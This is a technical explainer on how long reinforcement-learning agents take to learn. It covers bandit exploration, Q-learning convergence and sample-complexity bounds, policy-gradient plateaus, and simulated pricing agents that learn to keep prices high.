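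Thompson sampling does well at both deployment lengths for which there is an estimate, but it isn't always the best choice. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues simulated a website that shows 100 items out of 1,000 at a time, over 20,000 rounds. Thompson sampling had a regret of 72 and a greedy rule 135, while UCB1 had 1,223. Cutting the UCB1 bonus to a twentieth of its size reduced its regret to 115. On a smaller version, with 10 items out of 50, the best-tuned UCB rule had a regret of 160 and Thompson sampling 183. They describe an approximation to Thompson sampling that needs less computation because it draws from a small set of candidate models. With fewer models it behaves more greedily, which can help over a short period but makes it more likely to settle on a worse option.

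### When the best option is the wrong target

All four rules aim to find the best option, which is a mistake when there are far more options than the agent can try. In Russo and Van Roy's example, the supply of wordings is unlimited, and each wording has a constant reward, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some untried wording is always better than the best one so far, so Thompson sampling never sends the same wording twice. Compared with the maximum reward of 1, it loses an average of 0.5 per decision, or 1/(2(1 − γ)) in total with discount factor γ.

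Now let the app stop at the first wording within ε of the maximum, where ε is a tolerance and no longer a share of random choices. The search takes 1/ε tries on average, and the unsuccessful ones lose less than 1/(2ε) between them. After that the app loses an average of ε/2 per decision, or at most ε/(2(1 − γ)) in total. The sum of the two is smallest when ε = √(1 − γ), which gives

discounted regret ≤ 1/√(1 − γ)

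The ratio between the two results grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The same reasoning applies to a fixed period of T decisions without discounting, where the best tolerance is 1/√T and the regret is at most about √T. With 140 decisions, the app should accept any wording within 0.085 of the maximum. It will find one after about 12 tries and lose at most about 12 walks, compared with 70 for Thompson sampling.

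Satisficing Thompson sampling extends this to noisy rewards. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) describes a version in which the agent draws a plausible success rate for every option, as usual. It then goes through the options it has already tried, in the order it first tried them, and picks the first whose draw is within ε of the highest draw. It tries a new option only if none qualifies. With ε = 0, this is ordinary Thompson sampling. In simulations with 250 options and 500 decisions, regret per decision fell much faster early on than under ordinary Thompson sampling.

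Russo and Van Roy connect the choice of tolerance to rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. This theory gives the fewest bits needed to describe something, such as a photograph, if the copy may differ from the original by a given amount. For a learning agent, the original is the full set of unknown success rates, and the "copy" is the option it chooses. Their rate-distortion function R(D) is the least information about the success rates needed to choose an option that falls short of the best by no more than D on average.

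This quantity can stay small when the number of options is huge. If each of 1,000 wordings is equally likely to be the best, identifying it takes about 10 bits, and with a million wordings it takes 20. Identifying the first wording within 0.05 of the maximum takes about 5.7 bits, however many there are. When a limit Γ on the price of information holds for every choice of target, Russo and Van Roy prove that some policy achieves

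discounted regret ≤ D/(1 − γ) + √(Γ × R(D) / (1 − γ²))

The first term is the permanent loss from accepting a slightly worse option, and the second is the reward lost while learning which option to accept. Γ is the square of the reward the agent gives up, divided by the information it gains. It has no counterpart in compression, where every bit adds the same amount to the message length. An agent may have to choose very bad options to get the information it needs.

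With noisy rewards and unlimited options, the agent's regret beyond the accepted loss depends on δ, the share of options that are good enough. Apart from logarithmic factors, this regret is at most of the order of √(1/(δ × (1 − γ))), and Russo and Van Roy construct cases in which no method can do better. If good enough options are very rare, lowering the target therefore does little to reduce the reward lost while learning.

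### Greedy choice with many options

Having many options also helps the greedy rule, which does so badly with two. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) study problems with at least √T options, where T is the number of decisions. For 140 decisions, that means 12 or more options. UCB1 tries every option once, so with 1,000 wordings it would spend the whole programme on first tries. They prove that it is better to pick about √T options at random and run UCB1 only on those. In their simulations, a greedy rule on a random subset did better still.

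The greedy rule still drops good options after bad luck, but when there are many options, another good one is usually left. For yes-or-no rewards, the proof shows that an option with a success rate of at least 90% has at least a 20% chance that its running average never falls to 80%. The agent may well lose a single such option, but if there are 20, the chance that all of their averages fall that low is at most about 1%. The greedy rule also wastes few decisions on options that are clearly worse, whereas UCB1 and Thompson sampling keep returning to them.

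For yes-or-no rewards, Bayati and colleagues prove that choosing greedily among about √T random options gives regret of order √T, the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. For normally distributed rewards, they could prove only a bound of order T^(2/3), although the rule did very well in simulations of that case too. Jedor and Louëdec (2021) find in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* that the greedy rule's theoretical disadvantage is smaller over shorter periods.

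The results depend on good options being reasonably common. Bayati and colleagues assume that the share of options within a small distance of the maximum is proportional to that distance, as it is when success rates are spread evenly. If only one wording in 1,000 worked, a random dozen would almost certainly miss it. Bayati and colleagues also tested a contextual version with 8,000 decisions and contexts taken from a set of images of letters. The greedy rule did well with 300 options but much worse with 8.

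### What failures look like in the logs

Designers can log how often an agent has tried each option, that option's average result, and the probability with which the agent made each choice. Several kinds of failure leave recognisable patterns in these records.

Early lock-in can look like success because the agent sends one wording nearly every time and its average settles at a steady value. The warning sign is that the agent stops collecting results for the other wordings before it has enough evidence to rule them out. If A has failed on its only try, and all success rates were equally likely beforehand, there is still a 36% chance that A's true rate is above 40%. Greedy rules fail this way after one or two results. Under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, the three-wording app picks A at random only once every 30 decisions on average, or once every 15 days. Explore then commit can lock in too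 early even after a careful test. With 30 tries of each wording, the margin of error on each average is about 18 percentage points, so the ranges for A and B can easily overlap on the day the app commits. If many copies of the app are running, another sign is that they settle on different wordings for similar users.

Thompson sampling can also get stuck on a worse option if its starting distribution is wrong and too narrow. If the designers give A a starting distribution equivalent to 100 trials with 20 successes, A's draws will rarely beat B's, and the log will show a low estimate for A based on hardly any real trials.

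Exploration that never ends leaves the opposite pattern. With ε fixed at 0.1, the agent keeps choosing B and C in about 3.3% of decisions each, long after A is clearly ahead and even though C is much worse than B. UCB1 distinguishes between B and C, but over a short period it can look almost as wasteful. By the approximation used for the table, it sends B or C in about 53 of the 140 decisions in the 70-day programme. With thousands of options, the most useful figure is the number of different options the agent has tried. If that number rises by nearly one with every decision, the agent is searching for the best option without enough time to find it, and setting a tolerance or searching only a random subset would help.

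ε can shrink too quickly or too slowly. Suppose the three-wording app sets ε = 1/t² after trying each wording once. If A fails its first try and B succeeds, there is a 91% chance that no random choice will ever pick A again. With ε = 1/t, there is about a 15% chance that no random choice has picked A again by decision 1,000, and even by decision 100,000 each wording has had only about 3.4 random tries on average. In the log, trial counts level off while the ranges for the wordings still overlap. In simulations, Auer and colleagues found that regret grew linearly when the constant in the schedule was too small.

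If ε shrinks too slowly, the agent keeps choosing at random after the ranges have separated. Under the schedule that can be set without knowing the gaps, (K × ln t / t)^(1/3), the agent still makes 27% of its choices at random at decision 1,000 and 7% at decision 100,000. By decision 1,000 it has picked C at random about 125 times, although 30 tries would normally have been enough to tell C from A.

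## Estimating learning time when actions have later effects

Learning takes longer when actions change later situations, partly because the agent can test an action only in the states it reaches. The reward for a good action may come many steps later, mixed with the effects of the actions in between. An action's long-run value also depends on what the agent does afterwards, so results collected while the agent still chooses later actions badly can make a good action look poor.

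### Twenty correct choices in a row

Suppose each attempt at a task consists of 20 choices between two actions, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if all 20 are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 2²⁰ attempts on average, or about once in a million. Every failed attempt earns 0, whether it contains one mistake or twenty, so failures don't help the agent improve. Making 2²⁰ attempts takes about 21 million decisions, or about 15 days at a thousand decisions a minute and 2,400 years at one an hour. If each correct choice earned its own reward and mistakes did not affect later steps, the agent could learn the right action at every step from a single attempt.

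Better exploration greatly shortens learning. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat that starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner is equally likely to hold treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. The boat reaches the chest only by moving right every time, with a small penalty per move. The agent does not know in advance which of its two actions moves the boat right in each cell.

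A greedy agent avoids the chest because the expected value of opening it is zero and getting there incurs a penalty. An agent that also values information, but only what the next step will reveal, soon gives up too. Once it knows how to move right from the first cell, doing so again incurs a small penalty and teaches it nothing immediately. Osband and colleagues estimate that agents relying on random deviations need on the order of 2^N attempts to learn. Epsilon-greedy would take longer, because with ε = 0.1, an agent that has learned to avoid the penalty moves right only 5% of the time.

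An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise. On each attempt it learns the right action in at least one more cell along the route, so it needs at most N attempts. With N = 20, that is 20 attempts of 20 steps each, or 400 decisions, which take about 17 days at one an hour. A method related to Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of long-run values before each attempt and follows it to the end. It needs at most 2N attempts on average. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration, because the agent accepts several losses in a row for information that comes only at the end.

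A small reward nearby can make the problem harder. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses a standard test called RiverSwim, a chain of six states in a river that flows left. Swimming left at the near end earns a reward of 5 per step, or 1,000 over a 200-step episode. Swimming right at the far end earns 10,000, but to get there the agent has to swim against the current for many steps without reward. Until it reaches the far end, all its evidence favours staying at the near end.

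### Q-learning on a two-state problem

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects one estimate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target, r + γ × max Q(s′, b).

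Suppose the reminder app makes one decision a day and its user is either fresh or tired. A fresh user walks 60% of the time with a reminder and 50% without, but a reminder leaves the user tired the next day. A tired user never walks, and recovers only after a day without a reminder. With γ = 0.9, never reminding a fresh user is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Sending a reminder adds 0.1 expected walks today but loses 0.45 later, so it is worth 4.65. For a tired user, sending no reminder is worth 4.5 and sending one is worth 4.05.

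The table shows eight steps with α = 0.5. All estimates start at 0, and the example uses average rewards instead of random ones to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Day | User | Action | Reward | Target | Estimate for that state and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fresh | remind | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 → 0.30 |
| 2 | tired | silent | 0 | 0.27 | 0 → 0.14 |
| 3 | fresh | silent | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0 → 0.39 |
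| 4 | fresh | silent | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.39 → 0.62 |
| 5 | fresh | remind | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.30 → 0.51 |
| 6 | tired | remind | 0 | 0.12 | 0 → 0.06 |
| 7 | tired | silent | 0 | 0.55 | 0.14 → 0.34 |
| 8 | fresh | silent | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.62 → 0.83 |

On day 2 the estimate rises even though the reward is 0, because silence leads back to a state that already has a positive value. Information about later rewards moves backwards in this way, one step at a time. In the 20-choice chain, the first success would change only the estimate for the last choice, and the estimate for the first choice would take at least 19 more attempts to improve.

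By day 8 the app correctly ranks silence above reminding for a fresh user, although both estimates are less than a fifth of their true values. It learned this because it tried silence on day 3, when reminding looked better. A greedy app would have sent a reminder that day and every second day from then on, and settled at 0.3 walks a day instead of 0.5.

### Convergence conditions and the learning rate

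In a finite Markov decision process with bounded rewards and a discount factor γ below 1, Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values with probability one if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For each state and action, the learning rates must also sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number. The environment's probabilities must stay fixed too, which they don't in a market where competitors are also learning.

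The condition on the sum ensures that the agent can correct any starting error. If α is 1/n² on the nth visit, for example, the rates add up to only 1.64, and an app that always leaves a fresh user alone would keep 84% of its initial error forever. The condition on the squares makes the noise die away. A constant α violates this condition, so the estimates keep fluctuating when rewards are random.

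An agent's behaviour may not converge even when its estimates do, because an agent that meets the first condition with a fixed ε keeps choosing some actions at random.

Learning rates that satisfy the conditions can still differ enormously in speed. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, prove that with α = 1/n the learning time can grow exponentially with the effective horizon. With α = 1/n^ω, for ω between 1/2 and 1, it grows only as a power of the horizon. The app shows why. If it always leaves a fresh user alone, each visit multiplies the error in that estimate by 1 − (1 − γ)α. The error starts at 5, and the time to bring it down to 0.5 depends on the schedule:

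| Learning rate on visit n | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| 1/n | about 5 billion |
| 1/n^0.8 | about 4,900 |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) | 90 |
| constant 0.5 | 45 |

With a rate of 1/n, the estimate is a plain average of all past targets. That works well for a bandit problem, but here the early targets contain estimates that were far too low, and the average gives them as much weight as later ones. The error shrinks like 1/n^(1 − γ), so halving it takes 2^(1/(1 − γ)) times as many visits. That factor is 1,024 for γ = 0.9 and about a million for γ = 0.95. The constant rate does best only because this calculation leaves out noise. With noisy rewards, the third schedule is the safer choice.

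### What early errors leave behind

Noise also makes Q-learning overestimate values, because the update takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The larger estimate is 1 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5. Q-learning then passes this overestimate back to earlier states.

Wang (2026), in *Understanding the Asymptotic Transience of Q-Learning via Distributional Expansion*, calculates how much of Q-learning's overestimate lasts. Wang compares Q-learning with a second calculation that uses the same data but always takes the estimate for the truly best action instead of the maximum. Q-learning's estimates are never lower than those from the second calculation. If each state has a single best action, Q-learning eventually ranks that action first permanently, after which no new overestimates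 are added. The existing ones shrink as 1/n under a common choice of learning rate, while ordinary noise shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n.

A smaller gap between actions makes the leftover error larger. In a two-action example with γ = 0.5 and a gap of at most 0.05, Wang proves that the average leftover error after n updates is asymptotically at least 1/(10 × gap × n). For a gap of 0.01 and 10,000 updates, this bound is 0.001, while the noise is of the order of 0.01.

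This error has little effect on which action the agent chooses. If the best policy leads to the same recurring set of states wherever the agent starts, the main part of the error is the same for every state-action pair, so it doesn't change their ranking. The error matters more to a designer who uses the Q-values as forecasts, since they will be slightly too high. Wang's analysis also assumes a simulator that updates every state-action pair in each round. A deployed agent updates only one pair per decision, so it would need many more than 10,000 decisions to match 10,000 rounds.

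### Bounds for finite Markov decision processes

Theorists have worked out how many samples an agent needs in the hardest task of a given size. Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. To estimate every long-run value to within ε, the best possible method needs a number of samples of the order of

S × A / [(1 − γ)³ × ε²]

In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) prove that Q-learning needs more samples, scaling with 1/(1 − γ)⁴ instead of 1/(1 − γ)³, and attribute the difference to overestimation. Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them can achieve the 1/(1 − γ)³ scaling.

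The factor S × A appears because the agent has to test each action in each state, and the ε² appears for the same reason that small gaps take many samples to detect in a bandit problem. Doubling the effective horizon multiplies the number of samples by eight for a fixed ε. But it also doubles the largest possible total reward, so if the designers set ε as a percentage of that total, the number of samples only doubles.

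For an app with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.95, the largest possible total is 20. Reducing the error to 0.5, or 2.5% of that total, takes 20 × 8,000 / 0.25 = 640,000 samples with the best method and 12.8 million with Q-learning. At one decision an hour, 640,000 samples take 73 years, and at a thousand a minute they take 11 hours. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and they assume a simulator that can produce a sample for any state and action on request.

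A deployed agent has to learn from the states it happens to reach. Ji and Li (2023), in *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time*, give the best achievable regret over one unbroken run of T decisions as roughly √(S × A × T / (1 − γ)³). Regret here adds up, over all decisions, the long-run reward the current policy would lose from each state compared with the optimal policy. In the same app, the average loss would fall to 0.5 after 640,000 decisions, but the proofs don't apply that early. An older method's guarantee of this size holds only after a burn-in of S³A²/(1 − γ)⁴ decisions, here 640 million. Ji and Li's own method has a burn-in that depends less on S and A, but it is SA/(1 − γ)¹³, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ decisions. With two actions and this horizon, it is shorter than the older method's only above about half a million states.

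Other tasks restart regularly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, study K episodes of H steps each, in which the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next. They prove that the best achievable regret in the hardest task is of the order of

min{ √(S × A × H³ × K), H × K }

and give a method that achieves it from the first episode. An earlier method had this guarantee only after S³AH³ episodes. Suppose the app restarts each week and makes 14 decisions a week for ten weeks. The square root is then 741, but the programme offers at most 140 walks, so the second term applies. In the hardest task of this size, no method can guarantee to avoid losing a substantial share of the reward. The square root becomes the smaller term only after S × A × H = 280 weeks.

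### Choosing among candidate models

The bounds grow with the number of states because they assume that an agent learns nothing about one state from results in another. Engineers usually know something about how states are related. A heating controller, for instance, might start with ten models of how a building gains and loses heat, and a few readings could rule most of them out.

Muehlebach, He and Jordan (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this approach for systems with continuous states and actions and no restarts. Their agent records how badly each model has predicted the next state. At regular intervals it picks a model at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the model's accumulated error, and uses a policy designed for that model. It also adds a little noise to its actions so that differences between the models show up. With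 m candidates and N decisions, regret is at most of the order of

d × (ln N + ln m) / Δ

where d is the number of control inputs and Δ measures how easily the data can separate the models. For the hourly controller's 1,680 decisions in 70 days, going from ten candidates to 1,000 raises this bound by only about 47%. Halving the separation doubles it.

The guarantee assumes that the true model is among the candidates, although Muehlebach and colleagues can relax this assumption if one candidate is closest to the truth in every situation. For a model with p adjustable parameters, the bound becomes √(d × N × p). A neural network with a million parameters would then have a bound of about 41,000 over the controller's 1,680 decisions. That bound is useless if each decision can lose at most 1, because the total loss cannot exceed 1,680. Earlier training could supply better candidates.

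### How far worst-case figures are from practice

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, compared several bounds with actual learning times. They listed every state of 155 benchmark tasks, mostly shortened Atari games and similar video games, and ran two standard algorithms on each for five million steps. PPO, which adjusts its policy directly, found the best policy in 95 tasks, and DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, did so in 117.

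The crudest bound assumes that the agent may have to try about half of all possible action sequences. In the tasks PPO solved, this bound was off by a median factor of 72 billion. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it gives about 10²⁵ steps, but both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. A bound for optimistic exploration, which multiplies the number of states by the number of actions and the length of the task, was off by a median factor of only 20. But it predicted poorly which tasks would be hard, and its rank correlation with PPO's learning times was 0.26.

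Laidlaw and colleagues found a better predictor by calculating each action's long-run value for an agent that acts at random afterwards. In about two thirds of the tasks, choosing the action with the highest such value is optimal. PPO solved 80 of the 104 tasks with this property and 15 of the 51 without it. The two-state app also has this property. If the app acts at random from tomorrow, leaving a fresh user alone today is worth 3.22 and sending one a reminder is worth 2.83. Sending reminders at random and comparing the long-run totals for each action would therefore be enough to find the best policy.

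Laidlaw and colleagues' more general measure combines how many steps an agent must plan ahead with how many random trials it needs after that. They call it the "effective horizon", but it is unrelated to 1/(1 − γ). Bounds based on it had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's learning times and differed from them by a median factor of 31. For the 20-choice chain with a single reward at the end, the measure is about 20, so it does not improve on the crude bound. Calculating it also requires a full table of the task, and they tested it only on tasks in which an action always has the same result. The designers of a deployed agent rarely have such a table or such a task, but if they have a simulator, they can use it to check whether random behaviour ever produces a reward.

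### Policy gradients and plateaus

PPO belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions in the direction that raises expected reward. A common design gives each action a a preference θ(a) and chooses it with the softmax probability

π(a) = e^θ(a) / (sum of e^θ over all actions)

In a one-step problem, each update with step size η changes the preference by

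η × π(a) × (reward of a − average reward of the current policy)

Because of the factor π(a), the preference for a rarely chosen action rises slowly, however good the action is. Suppose three actions give rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward is 0.144, and the second action's preference rises almost four times as fast as the best action's, so the policy moves towards the second action. Once it chooses that action nearly all the time, the best action has a small probability and an advantage of only 0.2, and progress almost stops. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports a three-action run with these starting probabilities that took more than 7,000 updates to escape this plateau. With the first two probabilities swapped, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates.

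The policy can also stall when all actions start out equally likely, if there are many of them. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that when only one of K actions earns a reward, the policy's expected reward can stay at least 0.9 below the maximum of 1 for a number of updates proportional to K. With a step size of 1, each update raises the good action's probability by roughly the square of its current value, so a policy that starts at 1/1,000 stalls for about 1,000 updates.

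Delayed consequences can make the plateau far longer. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a task with at most three actions per state in which the number of updates is at least

(c₁/η) × S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

before the average shortfall in long-run reward drops to 0.07. Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The method starts with equal probabilities for all actions and equal chances of starting in each state, and it knows every gradient exactly. Lack of data is therefore not the cause.

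The task is a chain in which the best action in one state gives a higher return than the alternatives only after the policy has improved in states further along. Until then, the updates reduce that action's probability. By the time the action looks good, its probability is so small that recovery takes even longer, which delays learning in the next state. Li and colleagues show that the learning time of each main state is at least on the order of the time for the state two places before it in the learning order, raised to the power 1.5. If one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later in that order take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

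The theorem applies to a specially built task with γ above 0.96 and at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ)⁶ states. At γ = 0.96, that is already 244 million times the constant. So the theorem doesn't show how long a typical task takes, but it rules out any general guarantee that softmax policy gradients will finish in reasonable time. Natural policy gradient, a variant that PPO draws on, needs at most about 1/((1 − γ)² × ε) updates with exact gradients, regardless of the number of states.

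Changing the update can also shorten the plateau. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) weight each term by how much better than average an action turned out and how improbable it was. They prove that, for bandit problems, a limiting form of this rule escapes from near a worse action in time that grows only logarithmically with the initial ratio of probabilities. The proof doesn't extend to policies whose actions share parameters, as in a neural network, but the rule still recovered faster than the ordinary one in a test with such a network.

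A plateau in the log doesn't show that learning has ended. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a learner that can decline to answer and loses reward for wrong answers. In one run, the policy that samples its actions escaped the plateau after about 11,500 steps. A greedy version, which always takes the most probable action, took between 30,000 and 50,000 steps to recover, so developers who tested that version would have seen no improvement for much longer.

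Some plateaus come from the algorithm's settings. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) finds that standard PPO configurations stall before ten billion interactions because their updates are too large given the noise in the data, which makes the policy move erratically around a local optimum. Changing the step size during training could start a plateau or end one. With more than a million parallel simulated environments, performance kept improving up to a trillion interactions. A single system making a thousand decisions a minute would need about 1,900 years to reach a trillion.

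## Allowing for other agents that learn at the same time

The estimates of learning time so far assume that the environment's rules stay the same while the agent learns. When other agents are learning too, the rules keep changing. Automated pricing is the best-studied case. Economists have tested whether pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners, and much of the dispute over the results is about how long the learning takes.

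### Why a lone learner's guarantees lapse

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, analyse a market in which two sellers each choose one of two prices in every period. The lower one, 1.47, is the competitive price: if both charge it, neither could earn more in a single period by changing. The higher one, 1.93, is the monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would choose. The table shows a seller's profit per period:

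| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| Seller charges 1.93 | 0.118 | 0.338 |

In a single period, a seller earns more by charging 1.47 than 1.93 whatever its rival does, although both sellers are better off if both charge 1.93. Over many periods, the best price depends on how the rival reacts. Against a rival that picks between the two prices at random, a seller earns 0.295 on average at 1.47 and 0.228 at 1.93. Suppose instead that both sellers charge 1.93 if their prices matched in the previous period and 1.47 if they differed. A seller that cuts its price once earns 0.368 in that period and 0.223 in the next, when both charge 1.47, before both return to 1.93. It earns 0.591 over those two periods, compared with 0.675 if it had kept its price at 1.93.

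Customers behave the same way in both cases, but the best policy changes because the rival's policy does. A learner that collected its data while the rival chose at random would have wrong estimates for the rival it faces later.

Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires fixed probabilities, and a rival that experiments and learns breaks this condition. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that no general theorem then ensures that the two learners will settle, or that each will settle on the best response to the other. Researchers have to run the learners and check whether this happened.

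Some weaker guarantees still hold when a rival is also learning. Exp3, a bandit method that is more likely to choose prices that have earned well, has a limit on its regret whatever the rival does. But this regret compares what the learner earned with what the best single price would have earned against the prices the rival actually charged, so it leaves out how the rival would have reacted. If both sellers have charged 1.93 for a month, switching to 1.47 appears to earn 0.03 more per period, even if the rival would have cut its price too. Keeping this regret low therefore tends to push a learner towards the competitive price.

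In simulations, sellers that learn at the same time mostly reach competitive prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning methods in a market where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every sale. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule had reached the competitive region. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed near the maximum. The theory behind UCB applies only when each option has a fixed average reward, which is not the case when the rival is also learning.

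Pairs of sellers settled within 10,000 periods when their methods used the rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned. Pairs without this information took a median of 600,000 periods, or 68 years at one price an hour.

### Two sellers that use Q-learning

Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs act as sellers, each choosing among 15 prices that ranged from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program bases its choice on the two prices charged in the previous period, so it has 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each, keeps a table of 3,375 long-run values. The programs have no information about demand and cannot communicate. They choose at random at first, and the probability of a random price falls as e^(−βt), where t is the period and β sets how quickly exploration fades.

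A run counted as converged once the best price in each of the 225 states had stayed the same for both programs for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all runs converged, after about 400,000 periods when exploration was limited and several million when it was extensive. With β = 0.00001, in the middle of the range, convergence took 850,000 periods on average. At that setting, each program still chooses at random 37% of the time after 100,000 periods, so its rival can hardly settle on a best price for each state.

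Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a share of the extra profit available from a monopoly:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

"Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (Calvano et al., 2020) reports 1,000 runs with two sellers for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and β, which sets how quickly exploration declines. The sellers' average profit gain over the competitive level was between 70% and 90% of what they would gain by colluding fully. In the main experiment, it fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

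High prices alone don't show collusion, since sellers may have failed to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Economists usually also require retaliation that makes price cuts unprofitable. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period after learning had finished. The other program then cut its price too, and prices typically returned to their earlier level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not retaliate, the profit gain was small.

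Den Boer and colleagues object that this price pattern doesn't prove collusion. They construct a pair of strategies in which a forced cut by the first seller produces the same response and recovery, even though the first seller never retaliates when the second undercuts it. Calvano and colleagues also provide more direct evidence by calculating the best response to each program's final strategy. In about half of the runs in their main experiment, both programs were playing a best response in the states they reached, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Many of the high prices were therefore close to the best that either program could do against the other.

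### Decades of learning and a horizon of hours

At one price an hour, 400,000 periods last 46 years, 850,000 last 97 years and three million last 342 years. At one price a minute, 400,000 periods would last about nine months, but a period has to be long enough for customers to respond to the new price.

The programs discount future profits by a factor of 0.95 per period, which gives an effective horizon of 20 periods, or 20 hours if they set one price an hour. Den Boer and colleagues use a more generous cut-off of 165 periods, which is still only about a week at that rate. They calculate that profits earned after that make up less than 0.1% of total discounted profit, whatever prices the sellers charge.

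During those 165 periods, each program makes on average fewer than one choice based on what it has learned. The rest are random, so early profits depend on which prices are on the menu. The average price on Calvano and colleagues' menu is 1.70, well above the competitive price, so choosing at random earns 0.280 per period instead of the competitive 0.223. Den Boer and colleagues used a menu centred on the competitive price, and random choice then earned over a fifth less than the competitive profit.

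Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the timescale is an open problem, and point out that average profits begin to rise long before the runs converge, exceeding the level that random choice would produce. 400,000 periods is therefore a poor estimate of when customers would first be harmed, but the early rise is modest and still comes long after period 165.

### When high prices become stable

The slow learning has a cause that more computing power would not remove. With only two prices and a memory of one period, each seller has just 16 possible strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could check all 256 pairs. They looked for pairs in which each strategy is the best response to the other when both sellers explore at a given rate. Only three strategies qualify, in each case with both sellers using the same one:

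- Always charge the low price.
- Charge the high price if both sellers did so last period, and otherwise the low one (grim trigger).
- Charge the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, and otherwise the low one (win-stay, lose-shift).

Always charging the low price is stable at any exploration rate. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift rely on retaliation, which deters price cuts only if the rival's reaction is predictable. With a discount factor of 0.95, grim trigger becomes stable when the chance of a random price falls below about 52%, and win-stay, lose-shift when it falls below about 29%. If exploration decays at rate β = 0.0001, the sellers reach these levels at periods 6,633 and 12,308. Before period 6,633, always charging the low price is the only stable strategy.

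In 1,000 simulated runs, the two high-price strategies began to spread at about these times. By around period 40,000, win-stay, lose-shift accounted for 41% of runs, grim trigger for 2%, and always charging the low price for 4%. The remaining 53% or so ended with strategies that were not best responses to each other. Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a good part of the high pricing came from incomplete learning.

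Faster decay of exploration brings the thresholds forward, but it also makes collusion rarer. When both sellers usually charge the low price, they can discover the value of the high price only by choosing it at the same time by chance. The probability of this is a quarter of the squared exploration rate, or 2.1% at period 12,308 and 0.008% at period 40,000. Several of these coincidences usually have to occur close together, because if one program starts to favour the high price before the other, it earns 0.118 while its rival undercuts it, and its estimate for the high price falls again.

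The expected number of coincidences after win-stay, lose-shift becomes stable is 0.0107/β. The table compares this number with the share of runs that den Boer and colleagues found ending in either high-price strategy:

| β | Win-stay, lose-shift stable from | At one price an hour | Expected coincidences after that | Runs ending in a high-price strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | period 1.2 million | 141 years | 10,700 | 55% |
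| 0.00001 | period 123,000 | 14 years | 1,070 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | period 12,300 | 1.4 years | 107 | 46% |
| 0.001 | period 1,230 | 51 days | 11 | 16% |
| 0.01 | period 123 | 5 days | 1 | 1% |

The 46% in the middle row is within sampling error of the 43% from the simulation above. Den Boer and colleagues also tried starting exploration at 29%, so that win-stay, lose-shift was stable from the first period. Learning was still slow, and only about 36% of runs reached that strategy.

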